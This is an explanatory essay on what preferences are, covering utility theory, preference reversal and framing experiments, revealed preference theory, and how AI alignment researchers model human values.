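# What it means to have preferences, and which entities have them: theories of human preferences and metatheories of preference

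## What is the difference between a theory of human preferences and a metatheory of preferences?

A preference is an attitude or disposition that ranks one option or outcome above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and some moral philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. A theory of human preferences describes what people prefer, how their preferences fit together, where they conflict and how they change. A metatheory of preferences explains what it is for anything to have preferences, what those preferences are for, and which things have them.

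A woman sets her living-room thermostat to 20 degrees. On a cold evening, one might say that both she and the thermostat "want" the room at 20. A theory of human preferences should help answer questions about the woman, such as how much she values warmth against money and whether she would still heat the room to 20 if the price of gas doubled. Whether the thermostat wants anything is a different sort of question. Two people can agree on every fact about the sensor, the switch and the boiler and still disagree about it, as philosophers have. To make progress, they need a view about what wanting is, which a metatheory of preferences should provide.

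The metatheory applies to the woman as well. Nobody doubts that she has preferences, but what makes this true is as open a question for her as for anyone or anything else. The two names label two questions, and using them doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer to either.

### Orderings, utilities, rewards and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, "She prefers 20 degrees to 17" compares two temperatures and expresses her attitude to them. "20 degrees is pleasant" is not comparative, because it evaluates only one temperature. "20 degrees is better than 17" is comparative, but it need not express anyone's attitude.

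Suppose she can spend the evening at 20 degrees for 4 euros in gas (Warm) or at 17 degrees for 2 euros (Cool). A preference ordering is a ranking of the options, and hers puts Warm above Cool. An ordering is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if it ranks A at least as high as C whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C.

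A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Warm might get 1 and Cool 0, but 70 and 3 would work equally well, since so far only the order counts. Some orderings have no utility function. If she cares about temperature first and looks at the cost only to break exact ties, her ordering is complete and transitive. But if temperature and cost can both vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers reproduces it.

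The gaps between the numbers start to matter once outcomes are uncertain. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* presents two ways of dealing with uncertain outcomes. One is to assign values to the outcomes and take the expected value. The other is to start from preferences over lotteries. For the first method, the lecture also raises the question of where the values come from and what they mean, which is a question for the metatheory.

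The textbook section *Constructing a utility function* gives a theorem that connects the two methods. If someone's preferences over lotteries meet certain consistency axioms, including completeness and transitivity, there is a utility function U such that she prefers lottery z₂ to lottery z₁ exactly when the expected value of U is higher under z₂. Let Cold be an evening at 14 degrees with a broken boiler, and set U(Warm) = 1, U(Cool) = 0.7 and U(Cold) = 0. If she can have either Cool for certain or a coin toss between Warm and Cold, she chooses Cool, because 0.7 is more than 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If U(Cool) were 0.4, she would choose the coin toss, although she would still rank the three evenings in the same order.

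"Utility" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, separates the sense that goes back to Jeremy Bentham, roughly happiness, from the economist's sense, in which an apple has more utility for me than an orange if I would choose the apple. The thermostat presumably has no preferences if preferring depends on expected happiness, but it might have them if preferring depends on choice and switching on a boiler counts as choosing.

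A reward function assigns numbers to actions taken in states, and researchers use it to represent what an agent is after. For example, when the room is at 17 degrees, turning the dial up might get 1 and leaving it alone 0. The same textbook section derives a reward function from a utility function by the formula R(u, θ) = U(f(u, θ)), where u is the action, θ is whatever nature contributes, and f gives the outcome. The reward for turning up the dial is then the utility of the evening that follows. Reward functions that aren't derived this way can differ from utility functions. *Utility Functions*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, states that a utility function must rank outcomes without exception. It adds that people seem to process rewards and losses separately, so adding up the two does not predict what they do.

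A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heat on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. Nobody disputes that the thermostat has this policy, and an engineer can open the casing and find the mechanism that carries it out. A woman who tends a stove by hand may follow the same rule. People disagree about whether a preference ordering underlies the rule in either case, and about what would make that so.

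### Studying human preferences

In June 2009 the LessWrong user taw tried to put numbers on a personal list of wants, and described the attempt in *Post Your Utility Function*. For each pair of wants, taw asked "If I had X, would I take Y instead?" and then the reverse, and very often answered no to both. Wants were fairly easy to compare within one area of life, but mostly not across areas. Two months later, the numbers looked completely wrong to taw.

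taw concluded that many of the pairs were incomparable, which would make the ordering incomplete. Two refusals are weaker evidence for this than they look. Someone who is exactly indifferent between X and Y may also decline both swaps. Another explanation comes from a commenter, who pointed out that people feel the loss of a thing about twice as strongly as the gain of it; that could produce two refusals even where a ranking exists. Still, this is the kind of evidence that a theory of human preferences has to deal with. taw took it for granted that there were preferences to find and asked about their structure. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, did much the same on a larger scale in 2019, with a research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a utility function.

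A theory of human preferences can also include general claims about human beings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies several assumptions behind much work on AI, including the descriptive thesis that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences. It separately lists the normative thesis that rational agency can be characterised as maximising expected utility. The descriptive thesis could be true without settling whether fitting such a model is what it means to have preferences or only a sign of having them.

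### Three questions inside the metatheory

"What is it to have preferences?" combines three questions that are worth separating. The nature question is what having a preference consists in, such as a disposition to choose or a certain kind of inner state. The content question is what makes a preference a preference for one outcome rather than another. The bearer question is which entities have preferences.

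The content question is the least familiar, but the thermostat can illustrate it. If a hot lamp next to the sensor keeps its reading at 20°C, the boiler stays off and the room falls to 15°C. If the thermostat wants anything, does it want the sensor at 20°C, which it has, or the room at 20°C, which it doesn't have? Its behaviour before the lamp was added was consistent with both.

People have argued that humans, too, only ever want states of their own minds. They reason that the outside world can affect a decision only through the state of the decider's mind, so the decider can only judge between anticipated experiences. On this view, someone who would die for others must expect a burst of satisfaction just before death. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, Peter de Blanc (2009) replied that this argument confuses where a calculation happens with what it is about. A person making a decision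 imagines the futures that a plan might lead to. She can rank those futures by how she would feel in them or by how many people are alive in them, and the second ranking can satisfy the axioms just as well.

De Blanc's reply is sound, I think most readers would agree, as a defence of the coherence of preferences about the world.

It does not establish that human beings have such preferences. A commenter on the post offered a thought experiment that bears more directly on that question. Pill A heals a dying friend but leaves the chooser convinced for life that the friend is dead. Pill B lets the friend die but leaves the chooser convinced that the friend is well. The commenter expected people to choose Pill A, which makes no sense if they care only about their own future states of mind. The thought experiment supplies no data, but few people will find the prediction surprising.

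An answer to one of the three questions need not answer the others. A philosopher might answer the nature question by saying that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to bring about X when both are possible. This doesn't resolve the lamp example, because one can describe the thermostat's disposition as a disposition towards warm rooms or towards warm sensors. It also leaves the bearer question open until the philosopher explains whether a stream that always runs into the lower of two hollows "brings about" anything. A dog owner who is sure that her dog prefers chicken to biscuits has answered the bearer question for dogs, but she may have no view about what the preference consists in. An engineer may hold that the designer's intentions make the thermostat a device for regulating rooms, not sensors, and still deny that it prefers anything.

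The answers to these questions affect one another, and they affect the study of human beings. Psychologists can look for people whose preferences run in a circle, which would violate transitivity. But the philosopher Donald Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers meant, and he thought that we must likewise interpret "preferred to" so that it is transitive. On his view, an apparent circle is a reason to look again at what the person prefers. Commenters under de Blanc's post argued about an agent who heads for Alaska when in Boston, for California when in Alaska, and for Boston when in California. One claimed that a utility function can describe this agent. Another agreed, but said this works only because "Alaska, starting from Boston" has replaced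 "Alaska" as an option, which removes the circle. Whether anyone has found a circular preference therefore depends partly on how one decides what the preference is for.

### What would cover an alarm system, a thermostat and a human?

The discussion under *Post Your Utility Function* moved from what people want to whether anything has preferences at all. One participant gave the example of an alarm system that uses a camera to detect movement and calls the police when it detects an intruder. The owner delegates part of a decision to the system, which then decides by itself, according to the part of the owner's values that it implements. Another participant asked whether such a system has preferences about the world or merely produces outputs from inputs, and argued that humans are no different from it. On this sceptical view, brains attach the label "preference" to patterns of behaviour to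 predict what other creatures will do, and the world contains only the behaviour. If the alarm's preferences really belong to its maker, then by the same reasoning ours belong to natural selection, and if natural selection has no preferences, then nobody does.

The sceptic eventually asked for a definition of preference that would cover an alarm system, a thermostat and a human, since the everyday notion does not. The answer was that preference is an ordering of lotteries over possible worlds, ideally one established by expected utility, and that the agent is usually part of the world. Given what it knows, the agent tries to find actions that make the world rank as high as possible in this ordering. The sceptic accepted this as a useful technical notion, unrelated to the preferences that people feel, and then asked how an agent could be said to determine the world when it has only its own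 model of the world to work with.

The answer explains well what sort of object a preference ordering is. It is the definition from decision theory, applied to whole worlds instead of evenings. But it falls short of what the sceptic needed, because anyone can write down two different orderings of possible worlds for the alarm system, and nothing in the definition makes either one the alarm's own. Adding that the agent tries to find the right actions doesn't help, because whether an alarm system tries to do anything is the point in dispute. The exchange half answered the nature question and made no progress on the other two.

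### The comparison with ethics and metaethics

The prefix "meta" suggests a parallel with moral philosophy. Ethics is the study of which acts are right and which things are good, while metaethics is the study of what it is for an act to be right and whether there are any moral facts. Someone can be certain that cruelty is wrong without having a view on what wrongness is. Similarly, a market researcher can find out that most customers prefer tea to coffee without having a view on what a preference is. The sceptic who commented on taw's post also has a counterpart in metaethics, the error theorist, who thinks that moral talk is about properties that nothing has.

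The parallel with ethics and metaethics fails in at least two places. First, ethics is normative, whereas a theory of human preferences is descriptive. It can include the fact that people have cruel preferences without implying that those preferences are good. This makes the metatheory closer to the philosophy of mind, which asks what it is to have a belief, than to metaethics. Second, ethics and metaethics deal with the same moral claims, but a theory of human preferences covers one species and the metatheory covers everything. There could also be theories of octopus preferences or company preferences, and a metatheory fitted only to humans might be wrong about both octopuses and companies.

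Many philosophers also think that ethics can proceed whichever metaethical view turns out to be true. The example of the traveller between Boston, Alaska and California suggests that a theory of preferences may be less independent of its metatheory. Researchers disagree about whether work on a theory of human preferences can begin without a metatheory.

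## What does a theory of human preferences describe?

Researchers have studied human preferences without waiting for a metatheory. Economists already had a theory in which a person has one stable ranking of outcomes and picks the option with the highest expected utility, but from the 1970s onwards psychologists reported choices that don't fit it. A theory of human preferences has to account for those choices. It also has to account for the familiar facts that people's wants change with their circumstances and that people have opinions about their own wants.

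### Choosing and pricing

In an example of what psychologists call preference reversal, people consider two bets. The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. If a bet is worth exactly its selling price to them, and they prefer more money to less, then their prices imply that they prefer the long shot, which contradicts their choice.

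The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under proper conditions. They described the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In the first experiment, each subject chose between the bets in six such pairs and also gave a selling price for every bet. One group of 44 received a flat fee. Another 46 played for money, and the experimenters picked one of their answers at random and carried it out. If the answer was a price, the experimenters drew a random offer. The subject received the offer if it was at least as high as the price, and otherwise played the bet. Under this procedure, someone who maximises expected utility does best by naming the lowest price they would actually accept.

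The flat-fee group chose the safe bet 127 times, and in 71 of those cases (56%) they had put the higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in only 14 of the 137 times they chose the long shot (10%). In the group that played for money, the figures were 69 of 99 (70%) and 22 of 174 (13%). Careless answers would also produce reversals, but those should run in both directions.

I doubt that these percentages show that incentives made reversals more common, although economists often cite them as evidence of this. The subjects who played for money chose the safe bet less often, so the 70% is a share of fewer choices. The typical reversal made up 27% of all the pairs seen by the group without incentives and 25% of those seen by the group with them.

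Collins and James (2015) report that preference reversal persisted through Grether and Plott's variations in method. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals became about equally common in both directions, which suggests that practice can remove the systematic part and leave noise. A common explanation of the systematic part is that naming a price for a bet draws attention to the amount one could win, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning.

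### The wording of the options

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Among 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the programme under which 400 people would die over one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so both groups had the same options.

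Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory. In this theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer to save 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths.

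One objection is that the effect comes from an ambiguity in the question. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the two versions shrank to 16 percentage points (59% against 43%). Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, on the research-methods blog Data Colada, repeated his procedure with about 98 people per condition instead of about 38, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". The effect has also held up outside North American classrooms. In data from 42 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, reported in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66% chose the sure programme when the question was about lives saved and 37% when it was about deaths, a smaller gap than the original but still a large one.

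Decision theorists usually treat framing effects as a failure of rationality, because they violate description invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, disagrees and considers the underlying mental processes adaptive. He also discusses the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's example of Agamemnon, who can describe killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to evaluate the act differently under the two descriptions, even for someone who knows that they describe the same act. Kühberger finds this harder to defend when the same project is described as having a "70% chance of success" or a "30% chance of failure".

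Whoever is right about rationality, a descriptive theory needs to explain what the students preferred. The percentages are consistent with three explanations. The students may have had preferences about programmes under a particular description, they may have had a settled preference about the deaths themselves that one of the wordings distorted, or they may have had no preference until somebody asked.

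### Preferences that depend on circumstances or on other preferences

Some apparent inconsistencies are easier to resolve because the preferences are conditional. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short post by Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who prefers oranges only after eating apples all week. These preferences can be consistent once the condition is counted as part of the option.

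The harder case is a person who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that she will still want apples. If a researcher asks her today what she will want tomorrow, her honest answer will be wrong. Armstrong therefore thinks that in practice one should assess preferences over time instead of at a single moment.

He adds that a preference about one's own preferences, or meta-preference, held at a single moment could in theory cover later changes in taste. If she wants to be free to follow her tastes as they change, that wish already includes the oranges, even though she can't foresee wanting them. A commenter thought that the wish to follow one's own unexplained whims was common and strong, and that meta-preferences of this sort would contain a fair amount of real inconsistency.

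### Armstrong's basic preferences and their synthesis

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda needs a theory with three parts: a definition of a person's basic preferences, a method for combining them into one utility function, and some guarantee that the result won't be terrible.

His definition starts from mental models. When the woman from the earlier examples thinks about a cold evening, she imagines the room, a blanket and her feet. Her model is partial because it leaves out almost everything else, including the gas bill. If she judges within this model that an evening at 17 degrees is worse than one at 20, that judgement is a basic preference. So is a judgement that some action was a mistake, or that someone is to be feared.

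Armstrong accepts only the models that people have, or would have, in "reasonable" situations. If a man would have wanted sushi had he walked past a sushi restaurant, he has a basic preference for it, even though he took another street. Armstrong excludes judgements produced by drugs or brain surgery, because these can lead people to endorse almost anything. He also doesn't want an AI system that carries out the synthesis to influence which situations count as reasonable.

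These basic preferences often contradict one another, so the next step is to combine them. In the simplest version, each preference gets a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum. Meta-preferences can raise or lower the weights of other preferences, and strong ones can change how the preferences are combined.

Suppose the woman has one basic preference for comfort and another for thrift, and can choose among three evenings: Warm (20 degrees, 4 euros), Mild (18.5 degrees, 3 euros) and Cool (17 degrees, 2 euros). The scores and weights below are invented.

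| | Comfort | Thrift | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mild | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Cool | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

She cares more about comfort, so Warm ranks first in the first sum. But she also thinks she is too soft about the cold and wishes she minded it less. If this meta-preference halves the weight of comfort, Cool ranks first in the second sum. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 0.45, Warm stays ahead. Cool overtakes Warm once the reduction exceeds one third, but her judgement that she is "too soft" doesn't determine how large the reduction should be.

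The result also depends on how the preferences are combined. For some preferences, especially those about what kind of person one wants to be, Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, which gives most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied. In the example, an ordinary minimum gives Warm and Cool a score of 0, because each completely fails one of the two basic preferences, and Mild wins with 0.4. Any of the three evenings can therefore come first under the same two basic preferences. Armstrong calls some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary" and would use them as a starting design that a person's own meta-preferences could revise.

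Armstrong insists on a single utility function because he thinks that events tend to push agents who don't maximise expected utility into doing so, and that it is safer to start with an adequate utility function than to drift into one.

Armstrong gives reasons to hope that the outcome of the synthesis won't be terrible, but they don't guarantee it. He argues that people mind permanently losing something precious much more than falling short of the best possible outcome. If future resources are vast and most preferences have diminishing returns, satisfying a minor preference will take little away from the others. And anyone who fears that the synthesis will go badly wrong has a preference against that, which becomes part of the synthesis. But as Armstrong points out, "terrible" remains undefined, and a full definition could serve as the utility function itself. His greatest fear is that the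 project will turn into an endless series of patches.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the scheme assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people want. If there are such facts, a synthesis of people's actual preferences might devote most of the world's resources to the wrong ends, since some of those preferences come with terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would give less weight to the meta-preferences in such cases, and that he would defer to a moral theory if given compelling reasons for it. Dai's objection allows that the synthesis could describe people's preferences correctly, but satisfying them could still lead to a bad world.

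### Worley's proposal: values as valence

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Gordon Worley (2020) models human values as the input to a decision process that produces both behaviour and preferences. His best guess is that this input is valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience, and that one can model valence as the minimisation of prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses. On this account, the woman's brain predicts a warm body on the cold evening, the signals from her skin don't match, and the mismatch feels bad. She turns up the dial, the mismatch shrinks and she feels better. Her preference for 20 degrees is a product of this process.

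Worley wants a theory that goes deeper than behaviour because behaviour leaves too much undetermined. Some preferences stay hidden because nothing has yet brought them out, and he hopes that a model of how the brain generates preferences would reveal them in advance. The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts that building safe AI requires such a theory. He also questioned whether it is easier to model what generates a thing than the thing itself, since he finds humans much easier to model than evolution, which produced them. Worley agreed that modelling the generator is harder, but thinks that the easier approaches will fail.

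Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, objected that valence is at the wrong level of description. He grants that the brain plausibly rates most decisions and predictions on a single scale, but he thinks preferences are regular patterns that we use to model decisions at a higher level, where we talk about agents who could have done otherwise. People use "values" to mean something close to preference, taste, intention and affinity, and Steiner thinks it is a mistake to apply the word to whatever enters the decision process at a lower level. Worley answered that the higher level matters but isn't enough, and that human values are partly a neuroscience problem.

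A difference in level can't refute the proposal on its own. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, which are also at a different level. But they can show that temperature varies with that motion, and Worley would need to show a similar link between valence and what people care about. The pill that heals a dying friend but leaves the chooser convinced that the friend is dead is a difficult case. Someone who takes it can expect years of grief, so she isn't choosing the future with the best valence for herself. Worley could reply that her choice depends on how the thought of each pill feels when she decides. That is plausible, but then valence is how her brain ranks the options, and her preference is still about whether her friend lives.

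### Do preferences capture what people value?

Worley and Steiner disagree about where to find human values, while Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to treating preferences as basic. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they call "preference" a thin concept because it means only that one option is better than another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, also describe what they evaluate. If we know only that a woman prefers one job to another, we can't tell whether she cares about the salary or her employer's honesty, so we can't predict well what she would think of a third job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a theory has to model how they do so.

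Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise "Boltzmann rationality", a model many AI researchers assume, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If U(Warm) = 1 and U(Cool) = 0.7, the woman chooses Warm 57% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's deviations from the best choice are systematic, not just noisy. In the disease problem, for example, 72% of people chose the sure programme under one wording and 22% under the other. If utility depends only on how many people live and die, the formula gives that programme the same probability under both wordings, whatever β is, so it can't match both results.

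A reward function adds up the rewards at each step, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of today's state records what someone promised last week. Utility functions over whole histories can express that value, but they can't represent the gaps in an incomplete ordering, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Slightly improving one option, say by adding 100 euros to a moving allowance, tests for a gap. Someone who was exactly indifferent should now want to move, while someone with a gap may be as undecided as before. The same test could have been useful for taw's list of wants.

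Their alternative model has three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A person first evaluates the options separately under each concept, such as comfort and thrift. She then weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, in a way that depends on the context, and leaves some options unranked where she can't. Finally, she acts on the resulting ordering. Because this ordering may be incomplete, they suggest representing it with utilities that are vectors or intervals instead of single numbers. They also propose explaining many biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. This might help an observer tell a person's goals from her errors. As Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018, observing her behaviour isn't enough to do this.

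A defender of utility functions can reply that thick values fit into a utility function as features, such as one for honesty and one for beauty, which the function adds up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that applying a concept such as helpfulness takes complex reasoning, for example about what the other person was trying to do, and that treating it as an observable feature oversimplifies it. I don't find this convincing as an objection to utility functions in general, because a feature can be the result of any computation. They also argue that a utility function assumes people can always trade their values off against each other. This is a better argument, since they cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. Armstrong could respond that his synthesis is meant to fill such gaps, but then the utility function contains rankings that the person never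 had.

### How alignment researchers define "values"

Much AI research uses preferences as a substitute for values. According to a research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026), preference-based approaches treat preferences as distillations of broader, more abstract concepts. For example, they treat fairness as a preference for models that avoid offensive stereotypes.

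Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common this is. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that had value alignment as a central topic. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

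The 79% is somewhat uncertain. The annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value in 75% of cases, but two people will often agree by chance when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it averaged only 0.22 here. Agreement was better on whether papers treated values as preferences, with a kappa of 0.47. The 82% probably overstates the share in alignment research as a whole because of the choice of starting papers. One of the four has "Human Preferences" in its title, and the others are about training language models, largely with human feedback, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. Even so, a striking number of papers about aligning AI with human values apparently don't explain what those values are.

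### What each proposal takes for granted

Armstrong's proposal assumes that to have a preference is to label situations as better or worse inside a mental model, and that the model determines what the preference is about. On this view, a thermostat prefers nothing, because it has no model in which one room is better than another. The proposal also assumes there is a fact about which brain states are models and which are labels.

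Worley assumes that values are a process inside the organism that reduces error and feels good or bad. This could apply very widely, because he said in his exchange with Steiner that the interesting thing about consciousness is feedback, and that many things are therefore conscious. A thermostat works by feedback, so he would need a further reason to exclude it. Steiner assumes instead that preferences are part of a way of describing a system. If so, whether a thermostat has preferences depends on whether such a description of it is a good one, and the theory has to explain what makes a description good.

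Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton assume that preferences come from reasons, and that the content of those reasons depends on the person's concepts. They apply this only to humans. It would be hard to accept as a general metatheory, because a dog can presumably prefer chicken to biscuits without any concept of what makes chicken better.

Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed rely on the simplest assumption, that choosing one option over another either is a preference or reliably reveals one. Grether and Plott's experiments are a problem for this assumption because their subjects chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Both the choice and the pricing are behaviour, so anyone who takes the choice as the real preference and the price as a mistake needs a reason beyond the behaviour itself.

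## Are preferences choices, mental states or interpretations?

Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Asking which bet she really prefers makes sense only if a preference is something other than a choice. Some economists think that preferring the safe bet is the same as choosing it over the long shot. Most philosophers of economics think that a preference is a mental state that helps cause choices. A third view, from the philosophy of mind, is that people have whatever preferences make the best sense of what they do.

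### Samuelson and the weak axiom

Economists used to explain purchases by the pleasure buyers expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and kept only the ranking of the options. The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to remove the psychology altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 1938 "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preferences in terms of choice.

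His proposal centres on a consistency condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a different one, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. The axiom requires that she never buy the rejected basket when she could have afforded the first one.

Suppose she spends 10 euros a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 1 euro and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week apples cost 2 euros and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket costs 10 euros in the week she buys it, but would have cost 8 in the other week. So each week she chose one basket over the other when she could afford both, and her choices were opposite, which violates the axiom. If she had bought 2 apples and 6 pears in the second week, she would not have violated it, because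 that basket would have cost 14 euros in the first week.

An economist can run this test using only prices and receipts, but can't tell from them whether the shopper is inconsistent or her tastes changed between the two weeks.

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so choices that satisfy it can still form a cycle of three or more baskets. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how later economists completed the programme. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further restrictions, and anyone whose purchases satisfy them all buys as if maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use functions of this kind to predict choices they haven't observed, although the programme was originally meant to remove utility from economics.

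According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in giving up mental states, and he may have changed his own mind. Beck thinks revealed preference theory still has considerable influence among economists. They disagree partly because the name "revealed preference theory" covers several claims. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) separate the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use from the claim that economic theories are about nothing but choices. Only the second claim answers the question of what a preference is. An economist can accept the first and still think that preferences are in people's heads. The word "revealed" even suggests this, since what a choice reveals would have to be something other than the choice.

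### The objection from belief

A woman takes an umbrella to work. Her choice can show that she prefers staying dry to having a free hand, but only if she thinks it may rain. If she is sure it won't, she may be returning the umbrella to a colleague.

Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by W, and she thinks the probability of rain is p. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the umbrella when p × W is greater than 1. Someone who thinks rain is 90% likely and doesn't much mind getting wet (W = 2) will take an umbrella, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Someone who thinks rain is 10% likely and hates getting wet (W = 8) will leave it at home, because 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would wrongly conclude that the first person dislikes getting wet more than the second.

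Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about her next meal. Beck adds that many economic models contain a utility function for what an agent wants and a separate function for how likely she thinks each outcome is. If the utility function only recorded choices, it should be enough to determine them, but in these models choices also depend on the agent's beliefs.

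The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a persistent critic of revealed preference theory, points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but not who wins. To explain her vote, we need to know whom she wants to win, and her past votes for other candidates are only evidence of that. Similarly, in game theory, a player can't plan her move without ranking the outcomes her opponent will later choose among, even though she never makes that choice herself.

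### Thoma's defence: what someone would choose

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the view that preferences are choices (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). She accepts that economists need to know what people believe, but argues that beliefs matter only for describing the options, and that preference itself can still be defined by behaviour. On her view, to prefer one option to another is to choose it, or be disposed to choose it, from a specified set.

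As Beck sets out, she places two conditions on how the options are described. The description must agree with the agent's beliefs about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature that would change the agent's choice if she believed it to be present or absent. Sam therefore chose "a spoonful of avocado cream", and her choice implies nothing about wasabi. The colour of the spoon belongs in the description only if it would make a difference to her. Thoma thinks this helps economists because they can study choices without taking sides in disputes about the psychology behind them.

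Hausman replies with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but eats at Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes Vesuvio is closed. On Thoma's account the two men made different choices, because Vincent chose Bella Napoli over Vesuvio, while Tony thought Vesuvio wasn't an option. But then nobody can tell what they chose just by watching them. Economists would have to find out what Tony believes, and Hausman thinks they can't do that without assumptions about what Tony wants.

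Hausman also objects to appeals to what someone would choose. If nobody has ever offered him a choice between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, the claim that he would choose toast is a prediction. That prediction assumes he has a disposition to choose toast if he came to believe that he had the choice. Hausman argues that a disposition that depends on a belief in this way is already a mental state. He seems right, but this only slightly weakens Thoma's position, which already includes beliefs in the description of the options. They still disagree about whether "preference" refers to anything beyond the disposition.

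Beck argues that Thoma's condition about relevant features reintroduces preferences under another name. A feature changes someone's choice because she cares about it, so listing the features that matter to her choices means listing what she cares about. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an observer could discover that Sam refuses anything she believes to be wasabi without knowing why she does. If the features that matter to Sam's choices are always the ones she cares about, that could equally be because caring about a feature is nothing more than such a pattern of choices.

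The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds neither side's treatment of options satisfactory. Suppose you pick an apple over a banana, and the apple might be wax. Decision theorists can describe your option as "an apple if it is real, a wax apple if it isn't", and represent your beliefs by the probabilities of the two cases. But if an economist knows only that you picked up the apple, it remains unclear why this is the right description of what you chose.

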